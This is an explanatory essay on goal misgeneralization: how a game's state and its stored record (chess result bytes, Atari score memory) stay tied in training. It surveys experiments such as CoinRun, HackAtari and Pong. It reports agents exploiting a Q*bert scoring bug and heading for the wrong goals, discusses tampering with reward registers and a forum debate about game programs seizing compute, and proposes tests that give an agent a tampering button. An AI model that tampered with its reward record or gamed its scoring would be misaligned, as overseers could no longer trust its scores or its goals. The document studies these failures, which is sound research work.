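# Training data in which a game's state and its physical record always agree

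## The argument: one game, two objectives, the same reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Games suit this method because their rules define success.

A computer game has a state defined by its rules, such as checkmate, and a physical record of that state in the computer's memory. In ordinary training the two always agree. A program that had learned to bring about checkmate would therefore play the same moves and earn the same scores as one that had learned to produce the memory pattern that records it, and nobody could tell from the scores which program training had produced. The two would behave differently only if the record stopped matching the state, for instance because the program gained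 a way to write to the memory itself.

### A chess program and one byte

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known chess program that learned by playing. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started with random moves and no knowledge beyond the rules, and reached a superhuman level within 24 hours of playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source program, saves its finished games in files for training. According to *File format training data?* (2018), a thread in the project's discussion group, the last byte holds the result, which is 1 if White won, −1 if Black won and 0 for a draw. The argument here uses a simpler byte, which holds 1 if the program won and 0 if it did not.

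The *game state* is the situation in the game as its rules define it, regardless of what stores it. It can be a position, a score or, here, the fact that the program won. The *record* is the physical thing that stores or reports the game state, such as memory bytes, a text file, a display or a sensor reading. A record that holds one value, such as the result byte, is a *register*.

The program chooses its moves using a *policy*, a rule that takes in a position and outputs a move. Here the policy is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. After each game, or *episode*, the training software computes a *reward*, which is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Training uses this number to strengthen or weaken behaviour. The *return* is the total reward in an episode, which here equals the reward. *Gradient descent* then works out whether a small increase in each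 weight would make well-rewarded moves more or less probable, shifts the weight slightly in the direction that makes them more probable, and repeats this over many games. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the program meets during training, together with how often each occurs.

AlphaZero's procedure is less direct because its network learns move probabilities and value estimates that guide a search through possible continuations. The result of a game still enters training only as a number.

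The *learned objective* of a trained network is what its behaviour aims at. Nobody writes this objective into the network, and it may differ from what the designers rewarded.

### The tie, stated exactly

Write *s* for the game state at the end of an episode and *m* for the content of the record. The game software fills in the record by a fixed rule *f*, so that in every training episode

*m* = *f*(*s*).

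For the chess byte, *f*(won) = 1 and *f*(not won) = 0. Now take two objectives, meaning two functions that assign a value to the way an episode ended. The game objective *G* depends only on the game state: *G*(*s*) is 1 if the program won and 0 otherwise. The byte objective *B* depends only on the record: *B*(*m*) is 1 if the byte holds 1 and 0 otherwise. These definitions make *B*(*f*(*s*)) equal to *G*(*s*) for a win and for a non-win alike, and so in every training episode

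*B*(*m*) = *B*(*f*(*s*)) = *G*(*s*).

A *tie* means that two objectives give the same value in every training episode. Their averages are then equal too. If *J*(π; *G*) is the average return that a policy π earns in training when the reward is *G*, then *J*(π; *B*) = *J*(π; *G*) for every policy.

In richer games too, any objective over game states has a matching objective over records, provided that *f* never stores two states of different value in the same way. If a byte stored 0 for both draws and losses, for example, no objective over that byte could match one that prefers draws to losses. The proof doesn't depend on how π plays, but it does assume that no policy can make *m* differ from *f*(*s*). That assumption is fairly safe for an ordinary chess network, because the network can only output legal moves, and a legal move affects the result byte only by ending the game.

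Gradient descent also treats the two objectives identically, because every weight update depends on the rewards, and the rewards are the same under both. Suppose two training runs start from the same weights and use the same random numbers, but one rewards wins and the other rewards bytes that hold 1. After a million games, the two networks will have identical weights. The designers' choice between the two rewards therefore does not determine what objective such a network learns.

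As functions, *G* and *B* are still different. The table shows where, for a million training games of which the program wins 55%.

| | Byte holds 1 | Byte holds 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Program won | 550,000 games; *G* = 1, *B* = 1 | 0 games; *G* = 1, *B* = 0 |
| Program did not win | 0 games; *G* = 0, *B* = 1 | 450,000 games; *G* = 0, *B* = 0 |

The objectives differ only in the two cells that never occur. A program could reach the lower left cell by *tampering*, which means changing a record without bringing about the state it should report.

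### A hundred games from the empty cells

Suppose the designers add 100 games in which they reverse the rule for the byte, so a win stores 0 and any other result stores 1. An extra input to the network marks these games. Without the mark, no policy could play them differently from the others, and the two objectives would favor the same moves even though they gave the results different values. All 100 games end in cells that used to be empty. Each is a *tie-breaking episode*, a training episode in which two otherwise tied objectives give different values.

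Let the reward follow the game. A policy that aims at wins plays the marked games like all the others and wins 55 of them. A policy that aims at a byte of 1 plays the ordinary games to win and throws the marked ones. Over 1,000,100 games the average returns are

550,055 / 1,000,100 = 0.550000 for the policy that aims at wins,

550,000 / 1,000,100 = 0.549945 for the policy that aims at the byte.

Pursuing the wrong objective lowers the policy's average return by 0.000055. The loss would stay just under 0.0001 even if the opponents in the marked games were so weak that a serious player would always beat them. The loss equals the share of tie-breaking episodes multiplied by the return the policy gives up in each.

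With a win rate of 55% over a million games, the standard error of the average return (the typical size of its random error) is about 0.0005. That is nine times the reduction in return, so an engineer who watched only the average would not notice it.

The 100 games may still have an effect, because winning a marked game rather than losing it is worth a full point, as in any other game, and gradient descent works on small batches of games. But a policy can follow the wrong objective and still come within a hundredth of a percentage point of the best score, so a high score is very weak evidence about the objective. Experiments are needed to find out how many tie-breaking episodes are enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these episodes distinguishing levels and covers training in which they make up 1% of the levels or less, compared with 0.01% here.

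If the software reads the reward off the byte, the policy that aims at wins is now the one that gives up the 55 points. A program that could write to the byte could then raise its reward without playing the game.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent trained where two objectives earned nearly the same reward. The agent moved on a grid, gained a point for each apple, lost one when a monster hit it, and could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were almost always present in the 25-step training episodes, so a policy that always preferred shields to apples scored nearly as well as one that preferred shields only while monsters remained. The training data contained information that distinguished the two policies, since apples earned reward and shields never did. In 200-step tests, the agent still kept collecting shields at the expense of apples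 after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, did not make this mistake.

### Objectives that differ from the training objective

The general question goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper considers networks that themselves search for good actions, and distinguishes the objective by which training selects the network (the base objective) from the objective the network uses in its search (the mesa-objective). Training keeps the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects this selection only through the policy it produces, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same policy in training score equally well.

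One of their toy examples is an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward until someone puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. In another example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes light will both press as often as they can. The delay would let an observer work out that the reward depends on the lamp, but the two agents still behave identically. Similarly, the source code for the chess byte may show exactly what the designers reward without establishing what the network itself aims for.

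Researchers define a learned objective differently. Hubinger and colleagues require an explicit search. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also counts implicit representations that play a similar role. Shah and colleagues ask only whether a system's behaviour in a given setting amounts to performing a task well, and they accept that several goals may pass this test at once. By their standard, a chess network in tied training has both goals, winning and setting the byte, and asking which one it really has is meaningless until the setting changes. If the objective is something inside the network, there may be a fact about which goal it has even during training, and researchers could examine the network to find out.

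### Equal fit and equal likelihood

The data fit *G* and *B* equally well by definition, so no experiment on tied data could show otherwise. Training may still be more likely to produce a network that aims at one than at the other. Similarly, infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a straight line, but a curve-fitting program may return the straight line every time. The tendency of a network and its training method to find one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well is their *inductive bias*. According to Shah and colleagues, when two settings of the weights both do well in training but behave differently afterwards, which one training produces depends on inductive bias and on accidents such as the random starting weights.

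Hubinger and colleagues argue that if the training data cannot distinguish many objectives from one another, most networks that do well will have an unintended objective, because there are many more ways to end up with an unintended objective than with the intended one. This conclusion doesn't follow from counting alone. It also requires an assumption about how likely training is to produce each objective. If inductive bias makes training almost always produce one particular objective, the number of others hardly matters. They partly address this by arguing that neural networks favor simple functions even when nothing in the training method penalizes complexity, and that several of the many unintended objectives will probably be simpler than the intended one. This is a reasonable conjecture about networks, but it needs separate evidence.

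An AlphaZero-style network seems unlikely to learn to aim at the chess byte. Its input is the board, which doesn't include the byte, so it would have to represent a memory location it had never observed, for no gain in reward. One would expect training to produce an objective about chess instead. That expectation is weaker if the input includes a record, such as a running score on a display, because reading a number off a display may be simpler than judging the position itself. So the game's state and its record can agree equally exactly in two set-ups whose inductive biases favor opposite objectives.

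A trained network may also fit neither description. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a forum post by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, found it plausible that trained systems will have broad abilities but no separate, clearly marked objective, and so will pursue no single obvious thing in unfamiliar situations. A chess network might contain many habits of good play and nothing that amounts to *G* or *B*.

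### Would a board-game program act outside its game?

Forum users debated this point using Go and chess programs as examples. Rohin Shah, later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, posted a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report in which Eric Drexler pictures advanced AI as a collection of bounded services instead of one general agent. In the comments, ESRogs asked whether AlphaZero, with continued training on Go, would eventually try to break out into the physical world for more computing power. ESRogs thought that it could become far better than any human at Go without doing so, but that there might be a theoretical threshold beyond which it would stumble on a sequence of moves that crashes the program.

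Shah answered that competence takes practice. If the network hit on such a plan, its first attempt would fail, and because the attempt had not helped it win, the gradient would make the behaviour less likely. He has some support in how narrow these networks are. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that although one design learned Go, chess and shogi, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Donald Hobson objected that an algorithm that got stuck so easily would be neither very intelligent nor very useful. He argued that people can notice that a good plan ought to exist, find it and carry it out on the first try. He conceded that gradient descent from an ordinary starting point probably cannot reach most of the dangerous escapes, but he did not want to have to rely on this.

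They disagree mainly about the program's ability, but the tie concerns its aims. More computing power would be equally useful to a program that aims at wins and one that aims at the byte, so seizing it would not show which of the two training had produced. The gradient in Shah's argument acts only on behaviour that occurs in training, so if no training game contains a direct write to the byte, gradient descent does not discourage one. The crash that ESRogs mentioned is more relevant, because it might leave the byte no longer matching the board, and the program would have reached one of the empty cells by legal moves alone.

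A participant in a different thread described a stranger route. A chess program that searches very widely early in a game may use up the computer's memory. The operating system may then shut down other programs to free memory, which lets the search look further ahead. Training reinforces the wide search because it wins more games. The participant admitted that whether the network could pick up such a small advantage depends on details of the implementation. Such a program would interfere with the rest of the computer without representing it. But it would really be winning its games, the byte would correctly hold 1 after each win, and *G* and *B* would stay tied throughout.

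### Two questions

Observers learn which objective a system follows when the two objectives diverge and the system remains competent. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) classifies reward tampering as a form of goal misgeneralization.

Shah and colleagues show why competence belongs in the definition. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and it trained beside a partner that always took the right route. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, so they could learn nothing about its goal from this. When they replaced the partner with one that took a wrong route, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, even though its input included its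 past rewards.

The new partner separated two objectives that had been tied, "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order", and the learner then followed the partner. The same questions apply to a game state and its record: what separated them, and which one did the learner then follow? If nothing has separated them, the learner's behaviour can't show which one it follows, however many games it has played.

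## Atari games: a score read from console memory

The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets learning programs play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Reinforcement learning researchers use it more than any other collection of games. Unlike the chess byte, which was an invented example, the bytes that store the score in these games are real. The software reads them from the console's memory and turns the score into reward. The learner usually sees a second record of the same score, the digits on the screen.

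### One point in Pong

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes two layers. The first is an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware and runs the original game code. The console has 128 bytes of working memory (RAM) for everything the game must track. The second layer reads the score from this memory and checks whether the game has ended. The reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next.

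This second layer needs separate instructions for every game because, as *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) notes, someone has to work out how to extract each game's score from its RAM. Gym Retro is a similar toolkit for other consoles. In its *Game Integration* guide, the instruction for reading the score in a Sega Genesis game consists of a memory address (16712270) and a format (a four-byte whole number).

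In Pong, two players use paddles to hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle. Suppose the agent leads 5 to 3.

1. The network chooses one of the six joystick actions that the game accepts, such as RIGHT, which moves its paddle vertically.
2. The emulator passes this input to the game program, which moves the paddle and works out where the ball goes. A few frames later the ball passes the opponent's paddle.
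3. The game program changes the agent's count in memory from 5 to 6.
4. The game program draws a 6 at the top of the screen.
5. The second layer reads the memory and computes a lead of 3. The lead was 2 on the previous frame, so the reward is 1.

In symbols, let *m*ₜ be the content of memory after frame *t* and *d* the rule that decodes it into a score. The reward is

*r*ₜ = *d*(*m*ₜ) − *d*(*m*ₜ₋₁).

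The rewards over an episode of *T* frames sum to *d*(*m*_T) − *d*(*m*₀), because all the intermediate terms cancel. The return therefore depends only on the contents of memory at the start and end. An objective defined on the game itself would count the balls that passed each paddle. The two objectives agree as long as the game program adds one to the correct count each time a ball passes a paddle.

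### Where the score is stored, and what the agent sees

Just after the point, the score exists in several places:

- the bytes in the console's memory;
- the digits on the screen;
- the copy that the second layer keeps so that it can subtract it on the next frame;
- the rewards and running totals in the training software;
- any saved copy of the emulator's memory, since the environment can save a game and restore it later.

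By default the agent sees only the screen, and most agents receive a reduced version of it. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes a pipeline that converts the picture to grey, shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks four such pictures so that the network can detect movement. The score digits take up a few pixels in each picture, if the cropping leaves them in.

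Bellemare and colleagues trained an agent that received all 1,024 bits of the console's memory instead of the picture. It could read the bytes that determined its reward, but it could change them only by playing. It scored 44 in Boxing, where the best of four screen-based agents scored 16, but only 304 in Zaxxon, where the best of them scored 3,365. To the researchers' surprise, it did no better overall.

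The number used in training may also differ from the change in score. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), some agents keep only the sign of each reward, so a target worth 200 points counts the same as one worth 10. These agents train on how many times they score rather than how many points they earn. In Pong the two are the same because every point is worth one.

### Can the score and its record come apart?

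The argument about the chess byte assumed that no policy could make the record differ from what the state implied. Console games have small exceptions, even in normal play. TASVideos' *RAM addresses*, a wiki page for players who study how games work internally, describes how Arkanoid for the Nintendo Entertainment System adds points to the score. The game first puts newly earned points in a waiting area in memory. A routine then moves them to the score, ten at a time while the tens digit of the waiting amount is above zero, then a hundred at a time. A gain of 120 points therefore arrives in three steps, and until the last step the score shows fewer points than the player has earned.

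With a delay like this, the two objectives give different rewards at particular moments but the same total over a whole episode, unless the episode ends before the routine finishes. The delay therefore does little to make training favour one objective over the other.

A larger discrepancy might come from a bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found one in Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. They trained networks with an evolution strategy, which in each round tried 798 randomly altered copies of the network, ranked them by game score and moved the weights towards a weighted average of the best 50. The top copy got about 8% of the weight whether it won by ten points or a million.

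One of the resulting networks completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million before the time limit. In 30 test games that differed only in their starting conditions, the same network failed to trigger this bug 22 times and got a low score each time it failed.

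The three training runs for Q*bert averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points over 30 test games each. OpenAI's evolution strategy averaged 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300 with the same training time. The scores from the first run had a standard deviation of 433,050. Eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would produce roughly that average and standard deviation.

Whether the game state differed from its record depends on what defines the rules. If the game's program defines them, the agent did score nearly a million, and the memory was right. The agent had not earned the points if the rules are what the designers intended, and in that case the memory, the screen and the reward were all wrong. Treating the program as the rules fits better because, as far as anyone knows, the program's own scoring awarded the points. But Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the bug occurred, and it may have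 corrupted the score in memory directly.

On either description, the bug let a network raise the score without completing the levels. Once a copy of the network had found the bug, training favoured raising the score, because the score was the reward. The result shows which objective the reward favoured, but it gives little evidence about what a network would aim at if both objectives had always earned the same reward.

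The score can also fail to reflect the purpose of the game when the program works as written and the memory records the points correctly. Another Q*bert network learned to jump off the pyramid when next to an enemy. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points for an extra life, and the network repeated this indefinitely.

Players of other consoles have gone further than any of these agents by using only ordinary controller input to exploit bugs that make games overwrite parts of their own memory, sometimes with new instructions that the console then ran. An Atari agent also acts through a controller, so whether it can tamper with the score depends on which bugs each game contains. A learner would probably struggle to find the necessary inputs by trial and error, because the sequence may be long and exact and may bring no reward until it is complete.

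### Changing the game by editing its memory

Researchers can edit the memory much more easily than an agent can. The original source code of the Atari games isn't public, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes the games by overwriting bytes while the emulator runs. It uses existing maps of which byte stores each property of an object. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, bytes 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black.

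Pong stores the position of the opponent's paddle twice, in bytes 21 and 50. Overwriting byte 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting byte 50 has no effect because the program ignores the new value and replaces it at the next step. Two bytes that always agree in normal play can therefore have different roles, and the only way to tell which one the program uses is to edit them. The same could be true of two copies of a score.

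The first version of HackAtari had 50 variations of 16 games. Its creators tested at least three people per game, as well as agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The table gives average scores for five of the variations.

| Game and edit | Agent trained and tested on original | Agent trained on original, tested on edit | Agent trained and tested on edit | People, original | People, edit |
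|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops moving after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Boxing: agent can punch with one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

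In the first four games, agents trained on the edited version did about as well as agents normally do on the original. The edited games were therefore learnable, and the usual agents' scores fell because of what they had learned on the original. In Kangaroo, even the agents trained without enemies scored nothing. The usual agents score by punching monkeys instead of climbing to the baby kangaroo, so removing the monkeys took away their source of points. A score of zero there isn't evidence that they had relied on a misleading feature.

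In a larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) expanded the collection to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. They tested several learning methods on 17 of the games, including DQN, C51, i-DQN, PPO and IMPALA, as well as agents that receive a list of objects and positions instead of pixels. Every type of agent lost a substantial part of its score overall. IMPALA still averaged above the level of expert humans on the edited games, but its scores fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games used for comparison with people. Agents that used decision trees over objects lost the least, about 20% overall.

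The researchers mostly chose edits that should make a game easier, so that a lower score wouldn't just reflect a harder task. To check that they did, the researchers had about 130 people practise an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both the original and one variation. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, though still by less than the pixel-based agents' scores did. This is good evidence that most of the edits did not make the games harder for people, but weaker evidence about why any particular agent failed, since a network may also do badly because a picture is unfamiliar.

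### The Pong agents that watched the wrong paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose decisions people can read. Each agent receives the objects on the screen, computes relations such as the distance between two of them, and chooses its action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree based its decisions on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

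This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. The researchers ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the paddle and the ball every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. A straight-line formula based on the paddle's height would therefore explain more than 99% of the variance in the ball's height. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

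To separate the two features, the researchers hid the opponent's paddle but let it keep playing. Both the readable agents and ordinary pixel-based networks fell to about the level of random play. Hiding an object might confuse a network for other reasons, so the lazy opponent in the table is a useful second test. It leaves both objects visible but stops the paddle while the ball travels towards the agent. An agent that tracked the ball should cope easily, yet the average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Random play scored −20.1, so the agents kept some of their skill. People scored about the same as the agents.

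Maps of what a network responds to had given conflicting results. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reported that as the ball approached, a strong Pong agent attended to little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. Maps by Delfosse and colleagues showed the ball and both paddles as important. Such maps show which parts of the screen affect a network's output, but not how the network uses them.

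Three changes removed the dependence on the opponent's paddle or greatly reduced its cost:

- Removing the opponent from the agent's input. The readable agents then played with the opponent hidden, and they scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for those that could see it.
- Adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. This changed the objective so that the ball's position mattered directly.
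- Training on games with the lazy opponent. The agents in the table then averaged 18.1 against it.

In the first result, agents with and without access to the opponent's position did equally well at ordinary Pong, so those scores can't be used to tell whether an agent relies on that position. The opponent's paddle also follows the ball with a delay, so their positions didn't match perfectly. This slight mismatch could have taught the agents to prefer the ball, but it wasn't enough.

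Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment, but the experiments mainly concern the information an agent uses. An agent that watches the opponent and one that watches the ball may both be trying to return the ball. One could also describe the first as trying to stay level with the opponent, and a low score doesn't show whether an agent has the wrong goal or the wrong way of locating the ball. The experiments show that a learner can come to rely on either of two visible features that nearly always agree. Experiments with coins and cheese in mazes test the choice between two possible goals more directly.

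### An experiment that would offer the choice

The HackAtari edits change colours, speeds, positions, enemies and mazes, and some versions replace the reward. Researchers make all of these edits. No agent could change the bytes that store the score, so the results don't show whether an Atari agent would choose to do that instead of scoring points.

Adding a button that increases the score in memory and training the agent as usual wouldn't help much, because the reward comes from that memory and a competent agent would learn to press the button. To find out what an agent has learned from data in which the score and its record in memory always agree, researchers have to wait until after the rewarded training to let it choose between scoring in the game and changing the record, and the agent has to know already how each option works.

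Pong could provide this with two extra buttons and a coloured border that indicates how they work. With a blue border, either button sends the ball past the opponent, and the game adds the point as usual. With a red border, the left button sends the ball past the opponent but leaves the count unchanged, while the right button raises the count and leaves the ball in play. The experiment would have three stages:

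1. The agent practises with both borders and learns to predict what each button does. It receives no reward.
2. The agent trains for reward with the blue border only. Every point then changes both the game and the count, so the two objectives stay tied.
3. The agent plays with the red border, with no reward and no further learning. The researchers record which button it presses.

The agent would need to choose actions by predicting their results. A network that had only learned habits might press whichever button it had used most in the second stage, so the researchers should also swap the buttons at random between games. They should check the agent's predictions with the red border, because an agent that can't tell the buttons apart has not chosen between the objectives. Because the environment can save and restore a game, they could test many agents from the same position. REALab, a simulated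 world that stores reward in blocks the agent can push, is another way to give an agent physical access to the record.

An agent that sees only the screen never observes the bytes in memory, so if it prefers the button that raises the count, it may be trying to change the digits on the screen. To test this, the researchers could add a third button that changes the digits but not the ball or the memory. They could alter the picture after the emulator has drawn it, or use a version of Pong whose source code they can edit, such as the one in JAXAtari, an open rewrite of Atari games.

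## CoinRun and the cheese mazes: which tied goal is learned, and how much data changes it

A low score in Pong could mean that the agent learned the wrong goal or that it locates the ball poorly. This ambiguity is less of a problem in games where the tied goals are two different places, because a competent agent has to go to one or the other when a test separates them.

### A coin that was always at the right-hand end

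CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a collection of games that generate their own levels. The player starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) put the coin against the wall at the right-hand end of every training level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward throughout training. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

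In the test levels, the coin was at a random place the agents could reach. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers describe their experiments as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

The coin still had some influence on the agents. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. The trained agents hit the visible coin more often than that, even when every training level had its coin at the end.

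The researchers then trained more agents with randomly placed coins in some levels. When 2% of levels (about 2,000 out of 100,000) had random coins, the agents ran past the coin far less often. Larger shares reduced this further. The researchers did not try any share between zero and 2%.

A second experiment used a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues also placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region from one training run to the next. The mouse kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often elsewhere in the region. This is probably because going to the corner first and then looking around takes only a few extra steps.

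### One network, two learned goals

"Reach the end" is itself ambiguous, because the coin always stood next to a wall. PPO, the training method, adjusts an actor and a critic on top of a shared network. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Training uses these estimates to judge the actor's moves.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, so different parts of a network may have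 different objectives even after a single training run.

The researchers also proposed a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all. It compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. One averages over possible goals *R*, and the other over fixed rules *d* that turn what the agent sees into a move:

*p*_agent(τ) = Σ_R *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

*p*_device(τ) = Σ_d *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

Here η is the probability of each goal or rule before anyone sees the path. By their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and *p*_agent is on average the larger of the two probabilities. They checked this on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they constructed. For paths that led to the goal's old location, the negative logarithm of the probability was 14.1 for the goal and 30 for the fixed rule, which favours the goal. For paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized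 route, it was 72 for the goal and 69 for the fixed rule, which slightly favours the rule. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the evidence from CoinRun is only how the agents behaved.

### Yellow gem or red line?

In a third experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random places in a maze, so location played no part. "Reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" were tied during training. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent followed colour rather than shape, going to the gem 89% of the time (*n* = 102, leaving out cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem).

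*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result, but found that changing only the random seed used in training could switch the preference to shape, so the result does not show a general preference for colour. It traced the behaviour to which colour channel (red, green or blue) the network happened to use to detect its target. Yellow light is a mixture of red and green, so a network that detects its target through the green channel would have trouble detecting a red line, whatever its shape.

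*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied the same kind of tie on a much larger scale. Its agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, which gave 12 possible goals. The researchers trained one agent on each goal, then trained a copy of each agent on each of eight second goals, which made 108 agents in total. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes the agent had never seen, with 100 episodes per pair.

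The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would more often choose the higher-scoring object. This was right for 89.73% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Training had not required this consistency, because the training mazes for these agents contained only one object.

Shape generally mattered more than colour here, the opposite of the yellow gem result. The cross shape had the strongest influence and black the weakest. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and the second goal's new feature gained much less value than it would have otherwise. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could significantly change the agent's final preferences. Two agents can therefore finish training on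 the same tied task and still behave differently when the tie breaks.

### Why one of two equally good features wins

A simple linear model shows how training can favour one feature when both predict reward perfectly. Suppose a network gives an object the score

*S* = *a* *w*₁ + *b* *w*₂,

where *a* and *b* measure how strongly its shape and colour come through in the input, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights that start at zero. When gradient ascent raises *S*, it increases *w*₁ in proportion to *a* and *w*₂ in proportion to *b*. The contribution of shape, *a* *w*₁, therefore grows in proportion to *a*², and the contribution of colour in proportion to *b*². If shape comes through twice as strongly as colour, it ends up with four-fifths of the score. Real networks are not linear, but the example shows that a tie in the data doesn't have to produce a tie in the weights.

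Experiments with image classifiers support a similar account. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. In some training sets, two of these features always varied together. For example, every triangle might be red, so either feature was enough to give the right label. They then tested how well a linear decoder could recover each feature from the trained network's activations.

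One of the two features was always much easier to recover than the other. Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture, in both types of network tested. The same order held before training, when the networks' weights were still random. Training sometimes made the less recoverable feature even harder to recover than it had been at the start, although that feature predicted the label perfectly.

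*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) also trained networks on images in which all the features agreed. Three quite different types of network favoured the features in a consistent order, and colour was a strong cue in a set of simple shapes. On photographs of faces, the networks tended to use ethnicity most, then gender, then age. These three features did not fully explain how the networks fitted the training data, so there was probably another tied feature that nobody had labelled. Someone who tests only two candidate goals could miss a third in the same way.

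*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports an experiment closer to the case of a board and a register. When a simple pattern and a more abstract symbol were equally present, the network favoured the simple pattern. Networks needed far more passes through the data to learn the symbols alone. A suggested explanation is that both solutions fit equally well and training settles on the one it can reach sooner. When the researchers added false examples of the simple pattern, the network began to use the symbol as well.

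How easy a feature is to learn depends on more than the feature itself. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares this to the principle of least effort in linguistics, where what is easiest for a speaker depends on anatomy and experience as well as word length. That may be why models relied on colour in some of these experiments and on shape in others.

Networks can even favour an easier feature over a more accurate one. Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string contained a feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained one that required a more complex calculation. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, but in some cases the networks suppressed it in favour of the easier, less reliable one. The Pong agents likewise relied on a paddle that matched the ball only approximately.

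Decoding a feature from a network is still only indirect evidence that the network uses it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that in networks trained to compute several features at once, easier features and features learned earlier took up more of the internal representation, even when the networks' behaviour was similar. Tests such as the one with the gem and the line avoid this problem because they measure behaviour directly.

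### How rare can disagreement be?

The CoinRun result raises the question of how few separating levels are enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues address this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, where they call the rewarded goal the true goal and the tied one the proxy goal. *V*(π; θ) is the average return of policy π in level θ under the true goal, scaled between 0 and 1.

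- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best possible *V*.

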